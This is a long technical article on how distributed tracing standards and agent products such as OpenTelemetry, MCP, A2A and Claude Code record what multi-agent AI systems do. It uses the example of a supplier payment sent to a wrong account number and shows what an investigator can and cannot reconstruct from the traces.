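start     end       span_id           operation
10:00:00  10:00:35  a1f09c3e5b7d2846  orchestrator: handle Maya's request
10:00:05  10:00:20  b27e4d10c6f83a95    mail agent: find account number
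10:00:08  10:00:09  c3586ab29e0d47f1      tool call: read mailbox
10:00:21  10:00:30  d40b91e7283c6f5a    orchestrator: prepare order
10:00:30  10:00:34  e5739c04fa1b62d8    payment agent: pay invoice
10:00:31  10:00:33  f6c82e5d0794b13a      tool call: send_payment
10:00:31  10:00:33  97d4106bce52f8a3        payment service: make transfer
```

Each indented line is a child of the nearest less indented line above it. The last two lines describe the same call, one from each side. Dapper put the caller's and the receiver's times into one span, whereas OpenTelemetry's libraries usually create a separate span on each side. The times come from different computers, so a payment service with a slow clock could appear to start the transfer before the agent asked for it. Sigelman and colleagues corrected for this using the fact that a request has to leave the caller before it reaches the receiver.

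An investigator can read the order of events and the calls between agents from this tree, but not that the account number came from the mail agent. The mail agent never called the payment agent, so their spans are only siblings under the orchestrator, and the tree would look the same if the orchestrator had ignored the mail agent's answer. In PROV, a `wasDerivedFrom` relation would record where the number came from.

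### Work that does not fit a tree

A span can have only one parent, which works well when a request splits into smaller ones but less well when results merge. Suppose the orchestrator had asked another subagent to look up the supplier in the company's checked list, and then compared the two account numbers. The comparison would depend on both searches, but at most one could be its parent.

In OpenTelemetry, a span link connects one span to another, in the same trace or a different one. The link contains the other span's trace identifier and span identifier, and it can have attributes that explain the connection. A span can have several links, so the comparison could stay under the orchestrator's main span and link to both searches. The orchestrator's software has to create these links, because tracing libraries can't generally tell which earlier results a step used.

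Links also help when a program saves up several requests and carries them out together, for example when writing to a disk. Sigelman and colleagues explain that such batches caused trouble for Dapper because each span belonged to one trace, so only one of the requests appeared responsible for all the work. If Maya's company sent the bank one file of transfers each evening, the file containing her payment could likewise appear to come from a single invoice. With links, the file's span could point to the trace of every invoice in it.

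Delays also make it harder to keep the work connected. Suppose a manager has to approve payments to new accounts and is away until Friday. The company could store the trace context with the waiting payment and continue the same trace on Friday. But programs normally send a span to the store only when it ends, so the orchestrator's main span would be missing until it ended, and a crash could lose it. The company could instead start a new trace on Friday and link it to the old one. This is usually more practical, but an investigator has to follow the link to see Maya's request. Either way, the connection is lost if nobody saves the context with the payment.

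The July 2026 version of MCP splits some tool calls into several requests. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, a server can respond to a call with a handle for a long-running task, and the client uses separate requests to check on, update or cancel the task. If a server needs confirmation from a person, it ends its response with a question, and the client sends the original call again with the answer. A payment that needs confirmation would involve two `tools/call` requests, perhaps minutes apart. Servers also may not treat requests as related just because they arrive over the same connection. If the client sends the same trace identifier with both requests, an investigator can at least see that they belong to the same piece of work.

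Retries can look similar in a trace, though they mean something different. If the connection breaks while a server is responding, the Model Context Protocol changelog requires the client to send the call again as a new request with a new identifier. The trace would then contain two `send_payment` calls, and the investigator would need the payment service's own spans to tell whether the money went out twice. *Observability in Agentic Networking* is a proposal for tracing agents on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software in data centers. It recommends one trace identifier for all attempts, because agents often change the arguments or even the tool when they retry. This groups the attempts but doesn't show which one replaced which. Linking each attempt to the previous one would show that order.

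Agents that message each other as peers may have no clear parent. Suppose the payment agent asks the orchestrator which invoice the transfer is for, the orchestrator asks what the bank will accept as a reference, and so on for twenty messages. If each message's span is a child of the previous one, the trace is a tree twenty levels deep, and it looks as if each agent had been working for the other. It might be clearer to give each agent's turn its own span and link it to the message it answers.

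Even in ordinary requests, child spans don't always finish before their parents. Sigelman and colleagues found that many programs at Google responded to their callers before their own subordinate services had finished. The payment service might also return "accepted" while the bank is still settling the transfer. The settlement span could then end after its parent, and an investigator who assumed all work had finished by 10:00:35 would be wrong.

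### Baggage

The trace context identifies a request but contains nothing about its meaning. W3C's *Propagation format for distributed context* (2024) defines another header, `baggage`, for values that an application wants to pass along. The orchestrator might send:

```
baggage: user.id=maya,invoice=INV-2093
```

Baggage and span attributes both consist of names and values. An attribute goes to the trace store with its span, and the next agent never receives it. Baggage goes to the next agent, which should pass it on, but it appears in the trace only if a program copies it into a span. If the payment agent copies `user.id` into its spans, an investigator can search for all payments that agents made at Maya's request. If no program copies it, the trace store may not contain her name, even though every agent received it.

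Programs may change baggage as they pass it along, and W3C assigns no meaning to the names of its entries. A platform must pass on all entries if there are at most 64 of them and they total at most 8,192 bytes. Above either limit, it may drop whichever entries it chooses. Baggage also works without tracing, since the two standards are independent.

Kubernetes' proposal uses baggage to carry a `user.id`, which identifies the person who delegated authority, and an `agent.id`, which identifies the agent at work. Both are meant to be used for decisions during the run, such as authorization and limits on the number of requests. Baggage is a weak basis for those decisions because it is an unsigned header that any program along the way can edit. A label like `user.id=maya` is useful for finding records, but it doesn't show that Maya asked for anything.

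Privacy rules also limit where the label can be sent. W3C forbids personal information in `traceparent` and `tracestate`. Baggage may contain it, but W3C advises application owners to keep sensitive values out or to remove the header when requests cross a trust boundary, such as from one company to another. If an outside firm runs the payment agent, Maya's company might therefore remove her identifier before the request reaches that agent.

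### Trace context in MCP calls

HTTP headers are not enough for agents, because many MCP servers run on the same computer as the agent and exchange messages through standard input and output, which have no headers. MCP therefore puts the trace context inside the message, in a field called `_meta`. The payment agent's call would look like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 12,
  "method": "tools/call",
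  "params": {
    "name": "send_payment",
    "arguments": { "account": "7731", "amount": 4800 },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
      "traceparent": "00-7c1e0d5a9b3f4e2688a4d1c7f05b2e93-f6c82e5d0794b13a-01"
    }
  }
}
```

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) *Overview* (2026) reserves the names `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage` and requires their values to follow W3C's formats. Most of the other reserved names have a prefix, but some software, including MCP's C# library, already used the trace names without one. According to the MCP proposal that settled the names, they were written down because traces would have broken between developers who added a prefix and those who did not.

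Every request must include the protocol version and the client's capabilities, but the trace context is optional, and support for it depends on the library. In March 2026 Kludex (2026) submitted code for the Python library that creates a span on each side of a call and passes the context between them, but it records nothing until the user sets up OpenTelemetry. The Ruby library's documentation, Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*, says only that the library leaves the three values unchanged, so developers have to connect them to a tracing tool themselves. Langfuse, which makes a tool for monitoring AI applications, tells its users that MCP clients and servers produce separate traces by default and that joining the traces requires passing the context.

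### Trace context in A2A calls

Google published A2A in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation two months later, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. A2A messages can travel over HTTP, so they can use W3C's headers. A2A's guidance for companies says clients and servers "SHOULD" take part in distributed tracing and pass trace context in those headers. In standards documents, a capitalized "SHOULD" marks a recommendation that developers may depart from for good reason. The more recent *Enterprise Implementation of A2A* gives the same advice with a lowercase "should".

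Developers have implemented this in different ways. AG2's *Tracing Remote Agents* describes a framework that sends `traceparent` as an HTTP header, so that the spans of both agents share one trace. Splunk's monitoring product puts the context into the metadata of the A2A message instead. Aion has written an extension to A2A that covers baggage as well. If the orchestrator writes the context into the message and the payment agent only checks for a header, the trace breaks even though both agents support tracing.

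Even when the connection works, the orchestrator gives the payment agent a trace identifier but does not receive that agent's spans in return. A2A treats agents as black boxes, and tRPC Group, whose framework implements A2A, points out that the protocol does not define how to send a remote agent's tool calls or reasoning steps. If an outside firm runs the payment agent, the agent's spans normally go to the firm's own store. Maya's company would see that its orchestrator had called the agent and when the answer came, and it could give the firm the trace identifier and ask for the rest. Google's *A2A Extensions* describes an optional extension that returns a structured log of the requests an agent made, but both sides have to support it.

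### Programs that coding agents start

A coding agent often starts other programs, such as a test suite or a script it has just written. The agent's connection to the user's editor can carry trace context, since the Agent Client Protocol, which many editors use for this connection, recommends reserving the same three names in `_meta`. But a script that the agent starts from the command line receives no MCP message or HTTP request that could carry the context.

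An agent usually passes trace context to a program it starts through environment variables, which are named values the program can read when it starts. OpenTelemetry's convention names them `TRACEPARENT`, `TRACESTATE` and `BAGGAGE`. The new program inherits the variables, and its spans join the agent's trace if its code reads them. Most ordinary command-line tools don't read them. If the payment agent wrote and ran a short script to call the bank, the agent's trace would show that it had started a script, but any spans for the bank transfer might end up in a separate trace.

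### When another organization breaks the chain

W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025) says that traces are often broken because a program along the way loses the context or restarts the trace. Under W3C's rules, a program that receives no `traceparent` creates a new trace identifier. If that happened at the payment agent, Maya's company would have one trace that ended with a call to the agent, the agent's owner would have another that began with a payment request with no recorded source, and each trace would look complete to the people reading it.

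The cause can be as simple as a dropped header. In February 2026 syn-zhu (2026), a contributor to kagent, a framework for running agents on Kubernetes, reported that a controller between the agents dropped HTTP headers, including `traceparent`. The proposed fix let requests bypass the controller and changed the Python code so that the receiving agents would read the header. A formatting error has the same effect as a missing header. The headers in Kubernetes' proposal contain span identifiers of 8 digits, perhaps shortened for readability, but W3C requires 16, so receivers would have to ignore a header copied exactly from the proposal.

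Some organizations restart traces on purpose. W3C allows this because an outside service could use a shared identifier to link separate requests, although it considers the risk more theoretical than practical and wants companies to keep restarts rare. A company that restarts a trace can still record the caller's identifiers, for example by adding an OpenTelemetry span link to the caller's span. protoLabs' *A2A Langfuse Trace Propagation* describes a similar approach, in which the receiving agent keeps its own trace and stores the caller's trace and span identifiers as searchable metadata. When its developers wrote the page, they had built the receiving side and still planned to build the sending side.

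If nobody kept the identifiers, the investigator has to match the two traces by details such as the time, amount and account number. MCP's request identifiers are little help, because a client may reuse one after receiving a response. Matching by time and amount would probably work for a single payment of 4,800 euros, but not for one of a thousand identical subscription fees sent in the same minute.

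A broken trace at least has a visible gap. It can be more misleading when an agent keeps no spans of its own but forwards the header unchanged, which W3C permits. If the payment agent did this, the payment service would receive the orchestrator's span identifier as the parent:

```
orchestrator: handle Maya's request
  mail agent: find account number
    tool call: read mailbox
  orchestrator: prepare order
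  payment service: make transfer
```

The trace is in one piece, all its identifiers are valid, and it appears to show the orchestrator making the transfer itself.

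## What do the OpenTelemetry conventions record about AI agents?

The operation names in Maya's trace so far were made up for the example. One developer might name the tool call `send_payment`, another `payment tool` and a third `bank.transfer`, and an investigator looking for every payment would have to know all three. Semantic conventions are agreed names and meanings for spans and their attributes. OpenTelemetry (2026) gives the example of web requests in different libraries and languages, where people who have never worked together write the instrumentation, the code that observes a program and creates its spans. If they all follow the conventions, web requests look the same in every trace, and an investigator can find them with a single search.

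The conventions for generative AI are meant to do the same for model calls, agents and tools. Most of their attribute names start with `gen_ai`.

### From a working group to a separate repository

OpenTelemetry formed a working group on generative AI in April 2024, according to Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026). That October, the contributor gyliu513 (2024) asked in *AI Agent framework Semantic Convetion* for conventions to describe the agents, tools and tasks in frameworks such as CrewAI and AutoGen. Version 1.39 added conventions for MCP. Version 1.40 added a field for an agent's version number, according to TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader*.

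OpenTelemetry (2026) created a separate repository for the AI conventions on 5 May 2026, and it had 123 open issues less than three weeks later. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the definitions moved there in version 1.42.0 of the main conventions so that they could change on their own schedule. The main repository now labels the old definitions deprecated, but Wang explains that this is only because they moved. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* directs readers of the old page to the new repository.

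The OpenTelemetry conventions were still not stable in October 2026, so a company that relies on the names they define should expect some of them to change. In spring, OpenTelemetry's own pages marked the conventions "Development", its label for conventions that may still change. Business Tech Navigator, a trade site, reported that the working group had released a stable specification in the new repository in June, but this was wrong. The repository's front page listed no releases that month, and when Wang checked it on 21 August, there was still no release and the conventions were still marked "Development". In October, *Day 29｜展望* (Fngi, 2026), from a series on monitoring agents, also described them as not yet stable.

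### The operations and their attributes

Each attribute has a requirement level. Software must always provide required attributes. It must provide conditionally required attributes when a stated condition holds, for example when the application has named the agent. Recommended attributes are optional but normally present. Opt-in attributes appear only if the user asks for them.

The attribute `gen_ai.operation.name` identifies the kind of operation. These six values matter most for Maya's payment:

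| Operation | What the span describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `create_agent` | Setting up an agent, usually on a remote service | The payment firm sets up its agent |
| `invoke_agent` | Asking an agent to do some work | The orchestrator calls the payment agent |
| `invoke_workflow` | A process that combines several agents or operations | The whole run, from request to transfer |
| `execute_tool` | One execution of a tool | `send_payment` |
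| `chat` | One call to a model | The payment agent's model writes the tool call |
| `retrieval` | A search of a data store | An agent searches an index of old invoices |

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires a `create_agent` span to record the operation's name and the AI provider. It conditionally requires the agent's identifier, name, version and description. It has no field for the person who created the agent. The agent was probably created weeks before Maya's request and in a different trace, so an investigator would need the agent's identifier to connect the two traces.

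The working group has split `invoke_agent` into two forms. The client form describes a call to an agent on a remote service, such as AWS Bedrock Agents. The internal form is for an agent in the same process as its caller, which is common with LangChain and CrewAI. Both conditionally require the agent's identifier, name and version, the model the agent requests, and `gen_ai.conversation.id`, which groups the messages of one conversation. If a manager approved Maya's payment on Friday and the company started a new trace for it, a shared conversation identifier could help connect the new trace to the earlier one. But instrumentation only has to provide this identifier when it is available. If the company's own code manages the conversation history, its developers may have to add the identifier.

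The required provider name does not always identify the actual provider. Several companies accept requests in OpenAI's format, so instrumentation may record `openai` when another company's model answered. The requested model's name and the server's address can help identify the system used.

A workflow span needs only an operation name and, if the workflow has one, its name. Under the OpenTelemetry conventions, software should create this span only when it can reliably tell a workflow from an agent. CrewAI has "crews" that are separate from its agents, so its instrumentation should record them as workflows. Google's ADK uses agents to coordinate other agents, so its instrumentation should record `invoke_agent` instead. A search for `invoke_workflow` could therefore find Maya's run if the company used CrewAI and miss an identical run on ADK.

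An `execute_tool` span can include the tool's name, description and type, along with the call's arguments and result. TinyFish describes the three types as `function` for client-side tools, `extension` for agent-side calls to outside services, and `datastore` for data access. The type helps a developer find where a failure happened. It doesn't indicate how much damage the tool could do, since a tool that reads exchange rates and one that sends money could both be extensions.

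Each `chat` span records one model call. It can include the model requested, the model that answered, and the number of tokens (short pieces of text) the model read and wrote. OpenTelemetry has a separate count for tokens used in reasoning, which measures the amount of reasoning but doesn't record its content.

For `retrieval`, the attribute `gen_ai.data_source.id` identifies the database, website or document collection that the agent searched, but not a particular document. If the mail agent had searched an index of old emails, this field would identify the index, and the investigator would still have to find the email with the false account number.

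The conventions also cover other model operations, and the set is still growing. In April 2026, *Add semantic conventions for GenAI agent planning operation* (Krishnachaitanyakc, 2026) proposed a `plan` operation because planning has its own duration and can fail on its own. By August, Wang had listed it among the current operations, along with operations on an agent's memory. The proposal added no new attributes, so a `plan` span might show that the orchestrator spent four seconds planning but not what it planned.

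### Maya's payment in the agreed names

Suppose the orchestrator and the mail agent run in one process at Maya's company, while an outside firm runs the payment agent. If both use the conventions and pass on the trace context, the trace would look like this:

```
10:00:00  invoke_agent orchestrator            internal
10:00:05    invoke_agent mail_agent            internal
10:00:05      chat example-model               client
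10:00:08      execute_tool read_mailbox        internal
10:00:09      chat example-model               client
10:00:21    chat example-model                 client
10:00:30    invoke_agent payment_agent         client
10:00:30      invoke_agent payment_agent       internal
10:00:30        chat example-model             client
10:00:31        execute_tool send_payment      internal
10:00:31          payment service: make transfer
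```

The payment agent appears twice, once for each side of the call, so counting every `invoke_agent` span would give four invocations in a run with three agents. The span names also describe only the kind of operation. The span at 10:00:21, previously "prepare order", now has the same kind of name as any other model call.

With every field filled in, the orchestrator's call to the payment agent might have these attributes:

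```
gen_ai.operation.name      invoke_agent     required
gen_ai.provider.name       openai           required
gen_ai.agent.id            agent_5512       if applicable
gen_ai.agent.name          payment_agent    when available
gen_ai.agent.version       2.3.0            when available
gen_ai.conversation.id     conv_2093        when available
gen_ai.request.model       example-model    if available
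gen_ai.usage.input_tokens  1850             recommended
```

And the tool call might have these:

```
gen_ai.operation.name       execute_tool
gen_ai.tool.name            send_payment
gen_ai.tool.type            extension
gen_ai.tool.call.arguments  {account: "7731", amount: 4800}
gen_ai.tool.call.result     {status: "accepted"}
```

The version number could be useful if the firm changed its agent that morning, because an investigator could check whether other payments by version 2.3.0 also went wrong. But the most important detail is the account number in the tool's arguments, which a trace made with the default settings would not contain.

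### What the model was told

The arguments and result of a tool call are opt-in. So are the messages that a model or agent receives (`gen_ai.input.messages`), the messages it returns (`gen_ai.output.messages`) and its standing instructions (`gen_ai.system_instructions`). By default, the span for the payment agent's model call might contain only this:

```
gen_ai.operation.name           chat
gen_ai.provider.name            openai
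gen_ai.request.model            example-model
gen_ai.response.finish_reasons  ["tool_calls"]
gen_ai.usage.input_tokens       1850
gen_ai.usage.output_tokens      42
```

The investigator can see that the model read 1,850 tokens and stopped to call a tool, but not whether its prompt contained 7731 or 7713, or whether the orchestrator mentioned Maya's limit.

The current version captures prompts only if users turn capture on, and there are good reasons for this default. An older version, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, warns that prompts may contain personal information that users don't want in a monitoring system and can exceed practical size limits. That version still allowed software to capture prompts, as long as users could turn capture off. For Maya's company, full capture would copy suppliers' bank details and employees' emails into a system that many engineers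 can probably read.

TinyFish describes three modes for handling message content: not recording it, recording it on the spans, or storing it elsewhere and putting a reference in the trace. The environment variable `OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_CAPTURE_MESSAGE_CONTENT` controls capture. In 2025, OpenTelemetry updated a Python package to support this variable and to upload content to outside storage. Outside storage lets a company restrict who can read the messages. But if the company deletes them after 30 days and the supplier complains after 60, the trace will refer to messages that no longer exist.

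An event named `gen_ai.client.inference.operation.details` can also carry the chat history, separately from the main trace. It is opt-in too, and Wang notes that OpenTelemetry doesn't yet support events in every programming language.

Captured messages could show whether the payment agent sent Maya's payment to the account number the orchestrator gave it. OpenTelemetry requires messages to be in the order the model received them, and its sample history includes a tool call with its arguments, followed by the tool's response. The payment agent's history would similarly contain the orchestrator's instruction and then the `send_payment` call, so the investigator could compare the account numbers. However, instrumentation may let users filter or shorten messages, so a long email might be cut off before the line with the account number.

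### MCP calls

The MCP conventions define one span for the client, here the payment agent, and another for the server that offers the tool. According to Wang, they also cover passing on the trace context and measuring how long operations take on each side. If the payment service runs an MCP server that follows the conventions, the investigator can use the server's span as a second record of the call.

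The conventions do not guarantee that MCP software will create these spans, and the payment service's operator may not want to share its spans with Maya's company.

### Why two tools that follow the conventions can differ

Version 1.37 of the OpenTelemetry conventions changed how software records messages. The older form, described in *Semantic conventions for generative AI events*, uses a separate event for each message, with names such as `gen_ai.user.message` and `gen_ai.tool.message`. The newer form puts the whole message history into one attribute, `gen_ai.input.messages`.

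OpenTelemetry told developers of instrumentation written for version 1.36 or earlier not to change what that instrumentation emits by default, so that existing searches wouldn't break. Users who want the newer form set the environment variable `OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN` to `gen_ai_latest_experimental`. Two companies using the same library can therefore record different fields if only one of them has set the variable. OpenTelemetry's notice refers to version 1.36 at the start but to version 1.34 where it describes the default.

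NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails supports both forms. Its code for the older form silently skips messages whose role has no matching event, such as `function`. A search for `gen_ai.input.messages` would find nothing in the older records, even if they contained everything Maya typed. Fngi warns that dashboards may likewise quietly lose part of their data after an update renames a field.

The "latest experimental" conventions also change between versions. A slightly earlier version of OpenTelemetry's agent page had a single `invoke_agent` span for both remote and local agents, and no workflow operation. It also recommended recording which model had answered. The later version omits that field from `invoke_agent`, so software that follows it may record the answering model only on the spans for individual model calls.

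Even tools that follow the same version can record different data, because one may include recommended fields that another omits. Conventions for a particular AI system may also specify a different format for span names, and companies can add their own attributes. Wang advises companies to stay on one version and test what their software emits. OpenTelemetry's standard way for software to state which version its data follow is a schema URL, but in June 2026 the new repository had only "TODO" under that heading.

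### Using agents to write instrumentation

A framework's agents don't appear in a trace until someone writes instrumentation for them. A developer normally has to find places in the framework where code can observe what happens, match the framework's operations to the conventions, test the result and update it when the framework changes. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (November 2026) describes a trial in which a team of AI agents does much of this work. The agents inspect the framework, propose a plan and write the code. They then use Weaver, OpenTelemetry's tool for managing conventions, to check the data that the code emits. Engineers review the plan and the finished code.

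This could help frameworks whose developers have no time to write instrumentation, and it might make the results more uniform. Weaver can check whether emitted spans have the right fields, but that check doesn't show that the code creates a span for every tool call. The engineers would also need to compare the trace with what the framework did.

### The fields against the five questions

This table compares the conventions with the five questions an investigator would ask about Maya's payment:

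| Question | Relevant fields | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| What ran, and in what order? | Span times, `gen_ai.operation.name`, `gen_ai.tool.name`, `error.type` | Covers only the operations that someone has instrumented |
| What information shaped each step? | `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.system_instructions`, `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result`, `gen_ai.data_source.id` | All but the last are opt-in |
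| Which agent asked which? | Parent span, `gen_ai.agent.id`, `gen_ai.agent.name`, `gen_ai.agent.version` | No field names the agent that made the request |
| Who authorized the payment, and within what limits? | None | Maya's instruction may appear in captured messages, as ordinary text |
| Did that authority still hold? | None | The trace has the time of the payment but no field for an expiry or a withdrawal |

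TinyFish reviewed the fields and reached a similar result for authority. It found no attribute for who authorized an agent, whether policy permitted a tool call, whether the call stayed within a stated scope, or whether a person approved it. The field closest to a permission is probably `gen_ai.tool.definitions`, an opt-in list of the tools available to an agent. If the list includes `send_payment`, it shows that the payment agent was able to send money, but not that it was authorized to.

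Developers have proposed several additions to the conventions. One of them, Krishnachaitanyakc's *Add gen_ai.agent.invocation.trigger attribute to invoke_agent spans*, would mark each invocation as `agent` if another agent delegated the work and `direct` otherwise. It was still open in April 2026. The proposal uses `direct` instead of `user` because a scheduled job can also start an agent. Maya's orchestrator would be marked `direct`, which would not identify her.

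In March 2026, another contributor proposed a larger set of agent conventions in *OTEP* (thegoo, 2026). It included a `human.override` span, for a person changing or overriding an agent's output, and a `guardrail.check` span. A maintainer replied that the existing conventions covered many of the ideas and that most of the others were under discussion elsewhere. Another maintainer closed the proposal on 1 April and invited thegoo to raise any remaining gaps with the group that works on the conventions. The `human.override` span would not have covered the ordinary case in which Maya reads the payment details and approves them unchanged.

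Microsoft already has a span for guardrail checks that records decisions such as "allow". The Kubernetes proposal, Kube Agentic Networking's *0033 Observability*, would add attributes for the outcome of permission checks.

The conventions also have no event for refusals. In *Proposal*, slovingu8688-beep asked for one that records when a system considers an action and deliberately doesn't carry it out, arguing that auditors often need proof of this. In January 2026, no one had yet assessed the request. Without such an event, a trace of the payment agent rejecting a suspicious account number might look the same as a trace in which it never considered paying.

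Maya's company could add its own attributes, such as `acme.approved_by` and `acme.limit`. Wang recommends keeping custom attributes alongside the standard ones, so general tools can still read the rest of the span. But as with PROV, the outside firm's software may not recognize the custom attributes.

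## What do agent frameworks and products record by default?

A supplier may ask about a missing payment weeks after it went out, when it is too late to turn on recording for that run. An investigator then depends on the settings the company had at the time, which are often the software's defaults. These defaults differ widely between products, including products from the same vendor.

### Whether there is a trace at all

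OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, records traces by default and sends them to OpenAI, according to Grafana Labs' *Observing agentic AI workflows with Grafana Cloud*. *Tracing*, an unofficial copy of the library's documentation, says developers can turn tracing off for one run or for the whole program. Organizations under a Zero Data Retention policy with OpenAI can't use tracing. A company that handles bank details might well have such a policy, and its developers would have to keep their own records.

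For agents that OpenAI hosts on its own servers, tracing is also on by default for new sessions, according to OpenAI's *Tracing*. OpenAI builds each trace after the agents finish a turn (one cycle of work), so an answer can arrive before its trace. A company that wants its own copies of the traces must request them, and each request returns only those that are ready.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, exports no telemetry until someone turns it on and chooses where to send it. Traces are in beta and need a further setting. Anthropic's *Observability with OpenTelemetry* describes the same defaults for the Claude Agent SDK, which runs Claude Code inside other applications. Claude Code keeps a transcript of each session on the user's computer, but it deletes transcripts after a set period, and Anthropic warns that their format changes between versions.

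According to Anthropic, settings stored in a project's repository can also turn off Claude Code's telemetry, unless a higher-ranking source, such as settings managed by the user's company, has fixed the option. Repository settings can't turn telemetry on or redirect it.

LangGraph, LangChain's framework for multi-agent systems, needs additional packages to produce OpenTelemetry spans. *Instrumenting AI Agents for the Agent Timeline*, from the monitoring tool maker Honeycomb, explains that these packages cover model and tool calls. The developer must supply each agent's name and the conversation identifier, because the packages can't infer them.

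### What text the records keep

OpenAI's hosted service records the agents' instructions, the input and output of each model response, and the arguments of tool calls, so an investigator could find the account number in the span for `send_payment`. If the tool runs on an MCP server, its reply is easier to miss because the dashboard shows it in a panel named "Call", and the panel named "Result" can be empty.

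Claude Code leaves out prompts, tool arguments and tool results unless the company turns each of them on. By default, its events about permission decisions also replace the name of a tool on the company's own MCP server with the placeholder `mcp_tool`, so a payment would look the same as a check of exchange rates.

With tool details turned on, Claude Code logs a tool's arguments in an event after the tool runs. It shortens only values over 512 characters, so an account number would appear in full. If someone refuses the call, Claude Code doesn't log this event. It records the decision in a separate event that names the server and the tool, but Anthropic doesn't list an MCP tool's arguments among that event's contents. An investigator might therefore learn that someone refused a payment but not which account it would have gone to.

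By contrast, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, hides the user's prompt by default but includes the arguments and output of tool calls in its events. It would therefore record the account number but not Maya's instruction.

Defaults also change between versions. According to Anthropic, current versions of Cowork, its agent for general computer work, send no message text or tool details unless a setting on the user's device turns them on. Some older versions sent both by default, so two users in the same office could leave quite different records if they run different versions.

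### How a subagent connects to its caller

OpenAI gives an example from a recorded session in which a main agent starts two subagents. The trace has three agent spans, 11 spans for model responses and 10 for tools. Reduced to the parts that matter here, it looks like this:

```
root agent
  tool: spawn_agent_call
  tool: spawn_agent_call
  subagent A
    tool: command_execution
  subagent B
    tool: notion.fetch
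```

The tree shows both subagents as children of the root agent, not of the calls that started them. An investigator would have to compare the times or contents of the two calls to see which one started which subagent.

Claude Code puts a subagent's spans under the tool call that started it. If the orchestrator ran as the main session and the payment agent as its subagent, the trace would be:

```
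claude_code.interaction                    Maya's request
  claude_code.tool                         start payment agent
    claude_code.llm_request                payment agent's model call
    claude_code.tool                       send_payment
      claude_code.tool.blocked_on_user     permission decision
      claude_code.tool.execution           the call itself
```

The payment agent's spans also have an `agent_id`. `parent_agent_id` identifies the agent that started it, but Claude Code omits this field when the main session started the agent. An investigator has to know that a missing parent here means the orchestrator started the payment agent, not that the record is damaged.

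In a handoff, by contrast, one agent passes control to another. In Grafana Labs' example for the Agents SDK, a triage agent receives homework questions and hands each one to a math tutor or a history tutor. OpenObserve, another monitoring company, says each handoff has its own span. In Maya's case, this span could show that the orchestrator passed control to the payment agent, but only the recorded messages could show whether it also passed on her limit.

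### Which agent should record the call

When one agent calls another, either agent's software could create the `invoke_agent` span. Honeycomb's *Instrumenting AI Agents* recommends that the calling agent create it. The called agent then creates spans for its own model and tool calls, under its own name.

This matters most when the other agent's records are missing. If only the payment agent created a span, and the outside firm that runs it didn't share its spans, Maya's company would have no record that its orchestrator had called anyone. The same would happen if the request got lost on the way. A span from the orchestrator would be available in both cases, although on its own it would show only that the orchestrator made the request, not that the payment agent received it.

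Honeycomb's two guides disagree about whose name belongs on the span. Its documentation defines `gen_ai.agent.name` as the name of the agent emitting the span, and its code example follows this by using the caller's name. But the documentation also has a set of rules for converting Claude Code's spans, and those rules use the name of the called agent:

```
                    code example                   rules for Claude Code
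span name           invoke_agent payment_agent     invoke_agent payment_agent
gen_ai.agent.name   orchestrator                   payment_agent
```

A search for everything the orchestrator did would find the first span and miss the second. The rules also label all other spans "Claude Code", including those that a subagent creates, so `send_payment` would look like the main agent's work unless the investigator also checked `agent_id`. The rules identify the start of a subagent only if the company has turned on tool details. Otherwise, they label it as an ordinary tool call.

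### Whose name is attached

Claude Code's events include account identifiers and, when available, the user's email address. Codex events include the identifier of the user's OpenAI account, according to Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (2026). Both work well for identifying who ran the agent when each person uses their own account.

The records identify users less well when many people share one application. Suppose Maya's company uses the Claude Agent SDK to build a payment assistant for all its clerks. The records then show the identity tied to the credential that the assistant uses to call Anthropic, so every clerk's payments appear under the same identity. The developer can add an `enduser.id` to each request, and Anthropic describes the resulting events as a per-user audit trail. But the application supplies this value, so it is only as reliable as the application's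 login.

The problem also affects agents in shared chat channels. When people tag Claude in a Slack channel, it works under one identity for the whole organization, and Anthropic advises against using the user fields to identify who tagged it.

OpenAI's guide to traces from its hosted agents lists each agent's identifier, name, model and instructions, but no field for a user.

### Guardrail results

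A guardrail checks an agent's input or output. In the homework example, one guardrail checks that a question is about homework. Databricks says that MLflow, a tool that can trace the Agents SDK, shows each guardrail check, the reasons for its result and whether it "tripped".

Suppose the payment agent had a guardrail against transfers above 5,000 euros. The record would correctly show that the check ran on Maya's payment and didn't trip, but it would show nothing about the account number. To interpret the result, an investigator needs to know what the guardrail tested that day, so the company has to keep old versions of its guardrails as well as their results.

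### Who accepted the tool call

Coding agents can delete files and run programs, so they often need permission before a risky step. Claude Code logs each decision as a `tool_decision` event. If Maya had made the payment from Claude Code, using a tool on the company's own MCP server, the event might contain:

```
event.name:       tool_decision
event.timestamp:  2026-12-01T10:00:31Z
user.email:       maya@example.com
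tool_name:        mcp_tool
tool_use_id:      toolu_2093
decision:         accept
source:           config
permission_mode:  default
```

The `source` field can have six values:

| Value | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `user_temporary` | The user chose "Yes" | Accept |
| `user_permanent` | The user chose "Yes, and don't ask again" | Accept |
| `user_reject` | The user chose "No" | Reject |
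| `user_abort` | The user dismissed the question without answering | Reject |
| `hook` | A hook, a check that someone added to Claude Code, decided | Either |
| `config` | Claude Code decided without an answer from the user | Either |

`user_temporary` is the strongest evidence of a person's approval. In an ordinary interactive session, it shows that someone using Maya's account chose "Yes" for this call, and `tool_use_id` links the answer to the call. It doesn't show whether Maya looked at the account number or whether her employer allowed her to approve the payment on her own.

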